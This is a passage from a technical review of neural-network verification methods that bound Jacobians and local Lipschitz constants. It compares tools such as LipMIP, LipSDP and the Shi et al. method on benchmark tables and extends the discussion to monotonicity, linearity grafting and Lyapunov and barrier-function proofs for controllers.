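Shi and colleagues compared these methods on classifiers trained on synthetic data with ten classes. The fully connected networks take 16 inputs, and each result is for a box around one data point. LipMIP and LipSDP had a time limit of 1,000 seconds, and the branching in the Shi et al. method had a limit of 60 seconds.

On a three-layer network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, LipMIP found the exact constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. The Shi et al. method gave an upper bound of 12.28 in 7 seconds, before any branching. LipBaB found the exact constant in under 3 seconds, so there is little reason to accept a relaxation for networks this small.

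The picture changes at 64 neurons per layer, where Shi and colleagues also varied the radius ε of the box:

| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm product | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |
| LipMIP | 15.49 | 15.71 | 102.64 (timed out) | 244.47 (timed out) |
| LipSDP | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
| LipBaB | 15.49 | 17.13 | 30.59 | 56.03 |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
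| Shi et al., before branching | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| Shi et al., after branching | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |

At ε = 0.05, LipMIP found the exact constant, 15.71, in 404 seconds. At ε = 0.1 it timed out with a bound of 102.64, three times the layer-norm product, which takes a hundredth of a second to compute. The exact constant at ε = 0.1 is unknown, but it is at least 15.71 because the larger box contains the smaller one. The branched bound of 16.30, which took about 14 seconds to compute, is therefore at most 4% too large.

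With 128 neurons per layer, LipSDP produced no bound within the time limit, and RecurJac's bound of 47.23 was hardly better than the product bound of 49.39. The Shi et al. method gave a bound of 35.66 before branching and 28.69 after.

The interval-based methods' bounds loosen most as networks get deeper. On an eight-layer network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, RecurJac gives 195.16 and LipBaB gives 963.83, both worse than the 180.87 obtained by multiplying the layers' norms. The Shi et al. method gives 35.64, or 30.32 with branching. LipSDP comes closest to it, with 49.00 after half an hour.

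### Results on image classifiers

For images, Shi and colleagues averaged the bounds over the first 100 test examples of each dataset. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is the only one on which the original rival programs could run. On a fully connected network with 20 neurons per hidden layer, the average bounds were:

| Method | Bound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm product | 3,257 | 0.00 |
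| LipMIP (timed out) | 14,219 | 120.5 |
| LipBaB | 948 | 62.8 |
| RecurJac | 1,091 | 0.2 |
| Shi et al., before branching | 688 | 5.0 |
| Shi et al., after branching | 397 | 52.2 |

The ranking was the same when the bounds were averaged over five networks trained from different random starting weights. The average was 734 before branching and 423 after, compared with 1,154 for RecurJac.

On a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST, a minute of branching lowers the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459. This is probably because the network has about 9,000 hidden neurons, and splitting resolves very few of the unstable ones in that time, whereas it can resolve a good share of them in the fully connected network, which has a few dozen hidden neurons. RecurJac takes 115 seconds to compute a bound of 12,515, while the method without branching takes 8 seconds.

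For larger networks, Shi and colleagues put RecurJac's interval relaxation into their own software and turned branching off. This is the cleanest test of their linear relaxation because nothing else changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the linear relaxation gives a bound about 4 times tighter for a four-layer network (18,638 against 79,275) and 12 times tighter for a six-layer one (1.05 million against 12.5 million). On TinyImageNet, the ratio grows from 5 to 28. The advantage increases with depth, as it did on the synthetic data.

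The layer-norm product for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network is 365 million, so a bound of 1.05 million is a large improvement. It is still useless as a certificate. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the winning score leads by 10. Each score can move by at most 1.05 million times the radius, so the lead is safe up to a radius of

10 / (2 × 1,050,000) ≈ 0.000005.

The smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can record is 1/255, about 800 times as large. By the same arithmetic, the bound of 397 on the small MNIST network certifies a radius of 0.0126, about three times that smallest change.

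It is unknown how much of the 1.05 million is real sensitivity and how much is looseness, because no exact method can handle the network and Shi and colleagues give no lower bound, such as the largest gradient at sampled points. Sampling would have narrowed the uncertainty without removing it, since in Jordan and Dimakis's tests on small networks, the largest gradient at random points was 33% to 42% below the true constant. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that networks with tens of convolutional layers, such as the ResNets that classify full-sized photographs, are still difficult for their method.

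### Where other methods do better

Shi and colleagues claim the tightest bounds among methods that relax the local problem. Their tables mostly support this, with some exceptions.

LipSDP is the most important comparison. At ε = 0.2, it gives 27.27, which is tighter than the 32.70 that the method of Shi et al. gives after branching. Without branching, their method gives 40.34, which is looser even than the product of the layers' norms. Shi et al. exclude LipSDP and this product from their claim about larger regions because, they argue, a local constant is meant for a small region. The comparison also holds only if the 27.27 came from LipSDP-Neuron or LipSDP-Layer, since a figure from LipSDP-Network would not be a proven bound.

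The conversion between norms puts LipSDP at a disadvantage in all of these results. If each of d inputs changes by at most ε, the Euclidean length of the change can be as large as √d·ε, so Shi and colleagues multiply LipSDP's bound by √d. With 16 inputs the factor is 4, so the bound of 27.27 comes from a Euclidean bound of about 6.8. For MNIST the factor would be 28. Shi and colleagues note that this is not LipSDP's intended use and give its results for reference only.

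They also leave LipSDP out of the image experiments, saying that all the networks are too large for it. This is doubtful for the fully connected MNIST network. Jordan and Dimakis ran LipSDP on a network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons in about 21 seconds, and a global bound only has to be computed once for all 100 images.

Jordan and Dimakis's own table, from 2020, shows a similar reversal between small and large regions. The figures are how far each upper bound exceeded the exact constant:

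| Method | MNIST digits 1 and 7, boxes of size 0.1 | Synthetic data, unit hypercube |
|---|---|---|
| LipMIP with a relaxed to [0, 1] | 39% | 362% |
| Fast-Lip | 63% | 388% |
| LipSDP | 114% | 39% |
| Layer-norm product | 213% | 997% |

The two columns differ in input dimension as well as region. The MNIST network has 784 inputs and the synthetic one has 10, so the conversion factor alone falls from 28 to about 3. Shi and colleagues' experiment with different values of ε isolates the effect of region size better, but it covers only one network and one data point.

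Local methods plausibly get their advantage from stable neurons, though neither paper tests this. In a small box most neurons are stable, so even crude relaxations are nearly exact, as the agreement at ε = 0.01 suggests. Most neurons are unstable in a large box, which leaves little local information for a method that lets each slope vary freely. LipSDP doesn't use local information, so a larger box doesn't loosen its bound, and its quadratic constraints preserve relationships between neurons that separate bounds on each derivative miss.

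RecurJac also gives a tighter bound than the unbranched Shi et al. method in one case, a two-layer network whose exact constant is 15.42. RecurJac gives 15.45 and the Shi et al. method gives 16.00. The cause is probably some difference between the two programs other than their relaxations, because the linear relaxation should never be looser than intervals when both use the same slope ranges. With branching, the Shi et al. method reaches 15.42 in 5 seconds.

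Branching does not always close the gap to the exact constant. At ε = 0.05, it stopped after 14 seconds of its 60-second limit with a bound of 15.82, above the exact 15.71. Impossible combinations of slopes may again be the reason, as on the four-layer network whose exact constant is 12.32. On that network, branching came within 0.4% of the exact constant in 16 seconds, while LipMIP took 382 seconds to find it.

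### Later methods

ExLipBaB extends LipBaB from ReLU to any continuous piecewise linear activation, including functions that sort their inputs or take a maximum. It computes exact global or local constants in any of the standard norms. Splittgerber's main results are global constants in the Euclidean norm, for networks with at most 13 inputs and a few dozen hidden neurons. ExLipBaB took 21 seconds on a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons and 11 hours on the bike-sharing network, which has hidden layers of 20, 16 and 8 neurons. It did not finish within 12 hours on a wine-quality network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons.

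Restricting the input region makes the computation much faster. For a version of that last network with a sorting activation, computing the global constant of 4.23 took six minutes. When Splittgerber limited every input to between −0.1 and 0.1, the computation took 5 seconds and the constant fell to 3.32.

Other researchers have tried to speed up LipSDP. One approach uses the many zeros in LipSDP's matrix to split the condition on it into smaller conditions. The running time of GLipSDP, a related method, grows only linearly with depth. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer in turn and passes a matrix on to the next. All of these methods compute global bounds in the Euclidean norm.

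*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) makes the layer-by-layer approach local. It first bounds how fast each neuron's pre-activation can change. Multiplying that bound by the radius of the region limits how far the pre-activation can move from its value at the centre. This narrows the range of the neuron's slope, which the next semidefinite program then uses. The fastest variant replaces each program with a formula.

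The tests used random networks of up to 70 layers, with up to 120 neurons per layer. GLipSDP could not finish within an hour on the deep networks with more than 60 neurons per layer. On one 40-layer network, the most accurate variant of the new method gave a bound more than ten million times smaller than that of LipSDP-Neuron applied in blocks. Such ratios reflect the test networks more than the method. On a 30-layer example, the product of the layer norms is 3 × 10¹⁰ but the gradient at the centre is only 0.0015, so the network is almost constant there. The gain is smaller on a trained network. For an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, the local bounds certify a radius on average 6 times larger than the product of the layer norms does.

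Splittgerber's ExLipBaB paper and Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local paper both cite the method of Shi et al., but neither includes experiments with it. A direct comparison with ECLipsE-Gen-Local would involve the same mismatch of norms as the comparison with LipSDP. Shi et al. warn that their bounds may become much looser in the Euclidean norm, because linear bound propagation bounds each entry of the Jacobian separately. This suits the l-infinity norm, which is the largest sum of absolute entries in any row, but the Euclidean norm also depends on how the signs of the entries combine. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has Euclidean norm √2, while the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has norm 2, although their entries have the same absolute values. ExLipBaB also works in the l-infinity norm, so this mismatch would not arise. On networks small enough for it to finish,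 it could supply the exact values that LipMIP failed to reach in 2022.

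## What derivative bounds are used to prove

How tight a derivative bound has to be depends on what it is meant to prove. The Shi et al. method computes a lower and an upper bound on every entry of the Jacobian, that is, on how fast each output changes with each input. In its last step, it uses these to bound the local Lipschitz constant. Taking the norm in this step discards the signs of the entries.

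The network f(s, t) = ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(s − t) shows what is lost when Jacobian bounds are reduced to a Lipschitz constant. Its Jacobian is (d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. On a box around the origin, both neurons are unstable and the entries lie in [0, 2] and [−1, 1], so f never falls as s rises but may rise or fall as t rises. On a box where the first neuron is always active and only the second is unstable, the entries lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1], so f never falls as either input rises. The local Lipschitz constant is 2 on both boxes, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

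### Monotonicity

A model is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, with everything else fixed, always moves the output in the same direction. For example, a lender might insist that a higher income never lowers a credit score. Bounds on the Jacobian can prove monotonicity. As one feature increases, the output of a ReLU network follows connected straight pieces. If the lower bound on their slopes is positive, every piece slopes upward, so the output rises.

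Shi and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting whether a person has a high income. They trained a four-layer network with 512 neurons in each hidden layer and took the first 100 test examples. For each person they let one feature run from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset, held the others fixed, and bounded the derivative of the high-income output. The table gives the share of people for whom each method proved that the output rises with the feature:

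| Feature | RecurJac | Shi et al. |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved a decrease for anyone.

Each proof covers one line through the input space, along which one person's weekly hours vary and their other features stay fixed. For 98 of the 100 people, the network's high-income output provably rises with weekly hours along this line. This doesn't prove that the network is monotonic in weekly hours for everyone, which would require letting all the features vary at once. That would make many more neurons unstable and the bounds much looser.

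Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gain and capital loss, but their results don't establish this, because a proof can also fail when the bounds are too loose. The tighter method proved monotonicity in capital gain for five people, and RecurJac's bounds were too loose to prove it for any of them. Loose bounds may also explain why the tighter method failed for some of the other 95. A few people in the data have very large capital gains, so the range to cover is probably long, and a long range makes more neurons unstable.

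Evaluating the network at points along the segment would help to separate the two explanations, since a drop between any two points would show that the output does not always rise. An exact answer may be feasible, because one can follow the segment from each kink to the next and compute the slope of each piece. Splitting the segment into shorter ones would also tighten the bounds, and proving that the output rises on every part would prove that it rises on the whole segment.

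If the network has a separate score for each of the two income classes, the predicted probability depends on the difference between the scores. A rising high-income score then does not guarantee a rising probability, so proving that the probability rises involves bounding the derivative of the difference instead.

### Lipschitz certificates and direct output bounds

For robustness, the single number is enough: a label is safe if its margin at the centre of the box exceeds the local constant times the radius. But a verifier can also bound the margin over the box directly, and for one box around one image this is usually the better route. Consider the margin

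m(x) = 1.8 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

for x between −2 and 2. It is 1.8 up to x = 0, falls to 0.8 at x = 1 and stays there, so the label is safe. The local constant is 1 and the radius is 2, so the Lipschitz certificate requires 1.8 > 2 and fails. Direct linear bound propagation succeeds. With x/2 + 1 as the upper line for the first ReLU and (x − 1)/2 as the lower line for the second,

m(x) ≥ 1.8 − (x/2 + 1) + (x − 1)/2 = 0.3.

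The certificate fails even though the constant is exact, because it is computed as if the margin fell at its steepest rate all the way to the edge of the box. The true minimum of the margin is never lower than the certificate's estimate, so with exact values the direct route always proves at least as much. In practice both routes use relaxations, and the derivative route must first bound the forward pass and then add relaxations of its own.

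A Lipschitz constant is more useful for questions about pairs of inputs. For example, some definitions of fairness require a model to treat any two similar people similarly. In the example, the output range guarantees only that two margins differ by at most 1, however close the inputs are, while the constant guarantees that inputs 0.01 apart have margins at most 0.01 apart. The constant also applies to every smaller box inside the region, whereas a direct bound that fails on the large box has to be recomputed for each smaller one.

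Lipschitz bounds are also used in training. Shi and colleagues describe training methods based on them as competitive with methods that bound the output directly, though their own work covers only networks that are already trained.

### Linearity grafting

*Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) uses the local constant to decide how to modify a network. Grafting replaces some ReLUs with straight lines with learned slopes and intercepts. A straight line needs no relaxation, so the verifier's bounds become tighter. Chen and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 to reduce the number of unstable neurons. Han and Kim choose, from the most unstable neurons, those with a wide pre-activation range and a large outgoing weight, since these should loosen the next layer's bounds most. They then retrain the network on adversarial examples, which are inputs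 altered to cause mistakes.

Their main comparison uses a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where each pixel value may change by up to 2/255:

| Training | Local constant | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| Certified training with interval bounds | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Grafting | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |

Verified accuracy is the share of the first 1,000 test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the box. The verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, bounds the outputs directly, so its proofs don't use the Lipschitz constants, which serve as a diagnostic.

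The constant is an imperfect diagnostic. A variant of grafting that chose neurons by their average sensitivity had a constant of 23.60, larger than that of interval training, yet its verified accuracy was higher, at 50.2%. Comparing constants across networks without also comparing margins can mislead, because halving a network's output weights and biases halves both the constant and every margin, leaving the network exactly as robust as before.

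Two newer certified training methods achieved higher verified accuracy than grafting, at 57.0% and 58.3%, with accuracy of about 71%. They took three hours to train, while a version of grafting reached 51.6% verified accuracy in 39 minutes.

Grafting a line with a slope of at most 1 can increase the local constant, although Han and Kim offer a proof that it cannot. Take the identity network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If 0.4x replaces the first ReLU (0.4 is the initial slope in their training), g becomes 1.4x for negative x, and the constant rises from 1 to 1.4. Their proof uses the width of the output bounds divided by the width of the box instead of the local constant. For the margin m above, the output range has width 1 and the box has width 4, so this ratio is 0.25, while the constant is 1. Han and Kim don't explain how they computed the constants in the table, so these can't be relied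 on as sound bounds.

### Stability and safety in continuous time

Proofs in control theory also depend on the signs of derivatives. A system's state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and a controller chooses an input, such as a motor force, based on that state. A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at the desired resting state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system takes, which proves that the system settles at the resting state. A *control barrier function* h is non-negative only at safe states, and wherever it is non-negative, some allowed input keeps it from dropping below zero, so a system that starts there can stay safe indefinitely.

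If time moves in steps, a verifier can check a Lyapunov function by comparing V at the next state with V at the current one. In continuous time there is no next state. If the state x changes at the rate v(x), the chain rule gives the rate of change of V as ∇V(x)·v(x), where ∇V is the gradient of V. The conditions to prove are then

∇V(x)·v(x) ≤ −κV(x) and ∇h(x)·v(x) ≥ −αh(x),

with κ and α positive. The first makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(−κt). The second lets h shrink no faster than e^(−αt), so h can approach zero but cannot cross it. For a barrier function, v also depends on the control input, and the condition only has to hold for the best input available. When V or h is a neural network, its gradient is a Jacobian, and the verifier has to bound it over a whole region of states.

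A Lipschitz constant is no help here. It limits how fast V can change, but it cannot show that V falls.

Separate bounds on the gradient and on v can also be too crude. For example, let the state be a single number, with v(x) = −x and V(x) = x². Then ∇V·v = −2x², so the first condition holds everywhere with κ = 1. On an interval [a, b] of positive numbers, interval bounds show only that ∇V·v is at most −2a² and −V is at least −b². These bounds prove the condition exactly when b² ≤ 2a², so b can be at most √2 times a. Fourteen such intervals cover the range from 0.01 to 1, but no finite number of them reaches zero.

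### Jacobians in alpha-beta-CROWN

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to prove such conditions with the verifier that Han and Kim used, which gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA. The user writes V, the controller and the system's equations of motion as one PyTorch program and calls a special operation for the gradient. auto_LiRPA then appends a backward graph that computes ∇V, and further nodes take the dot product of ∇V and v. Bound propagation runs through the whole graph back to the state x, so each bound is a linear function of x in which terms that depend on x in opposite ways can cancel.

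The verifier works on boxes, but V only has to fall in the part of the box where V lies between two levels c₁ and c₂. Li and colleagues therefore have it prove that at every point of the box at least one of three inequalities holds:

∇V(x)·v(x) + κV(x) ≤ 0, V(x) > c₂, or V(x) < c₁.

A second check shows that the system does not move outward at any point on the boundary of the box where V ≤ c₂. Together, the two checks prove that every path starting in the box with V ≤ c₂ reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time.

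The inner set is an exception because it is hard to build a neural network that satisfies the Lyapunov conditions exactly at the resting state. The proof therefore shows only that the system ends up near the resting state, not that it converges to it. Li and colleagues consider the difference minor because the inner set is small in practice.

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier can split the box of states in two, usually along the dimension where the box's width times the coefficient in the linear bound is largest. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. Splitting suits control problems, which often have only a few state variables, but would be impractical for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs.

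The bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so they can also guide training. On a model of a quadrotor drone moving in a plane, training with the bounds gave a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

This backward graph is the same construction that Shi and colleagues used in their 2022 paper. The tutorial does not cite that paper, but both build on auto_LiRPA and share an author, Huan Zhang.

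### Barrier functions by another route

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) use a different method to derive linear bounds on the gradient. It builds on a backward pass with interval bounds by Wicker and colleagues (2023) and a way of handling products by Eiras and colleagues (2024). They cite Shi et al. only as earlier work restricted to ReLU networks, although that paper's appendix extends the method to other activations.

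They write the gradient as a product of one Jacobian per layer and enclose each activation function's derivative between two lines. Starting from the output, they multiply the layers together one at a time. Each step involves products of two varying quantities p and q, which they bound with McCormick relaxations. If p⁻ and q⁻ are lower bounds on p and q, then (p − p⁻)(q − q⁻) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

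pq ≥ p⁻q + q⁻p − p⁻q⁻.

The right-hand side is linear. The upper bounds on p and q give a second such inequality, and any weighted average of the two is valid. Vertovec and colleagues weight them equally.

For an unstable ReLU neuron, this can reproduce the relaxation of Shi and colleagues. Let J lie in [−1, 1] and the slope D in [0, 1]. The two lower bounds on JD are −D and D + J − 1, and their average is (J − 1)/2, the same line as in Proposition 3. Unlike Shi and colleagues, Vertovec and colleagues then immediately replace J with its own bounds, which are constants for a ReLU network. Their procedure would return 2 in the earlier example with two hidden layers, where the uncertain entries p and −p cancelled to give the exact constant of 1. It is better suited to smooth functions such as tanh, because the lines bounding the derivative preserve the derivative's dependence on the state.

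To complete the proof, they also enclose the system's equations of motion between linear functions, then combine all the bounds into one linear inequality. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles, if there are two state variables) and check the inequality on each. If the check is inconclusive, they cut the simplex across its longest edge and check the pieces. Reversing all the bounds gives a test that can prove a candidate barrier function invalid.

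They tested tanh networks on six systems with two to four state variables, including a small aircraft that must avoid an obstacle and a cart that carries a pole. The baseline was dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers. The new method verified all six networks:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Seconds | Regions examined | dReal, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 | 1,432 | 635 |
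| 64, 64 | 5.8 | 3,554 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 144.7 | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 | 4,608 | none reported |
| 64, 64 | 2,146.8 | 3,026,098 | none reported |

On the problems dReal finished, Vertovec and colleagues' method was more than 300 times faster, running on an old consumer graphics card. They did not compare it with methods for ReLU networks because, they say, their networks use tanh, so the results do not show which method's gradient bounds are tighter. Running time depends as much on the number of regions as on the size of the network. The largest network took under three minutes, while one with two layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes and needed three million regions. Extra state variables increase the number of regions, since halving every side of a box produces 4 boxes when there are two variables and 16 when there are four.
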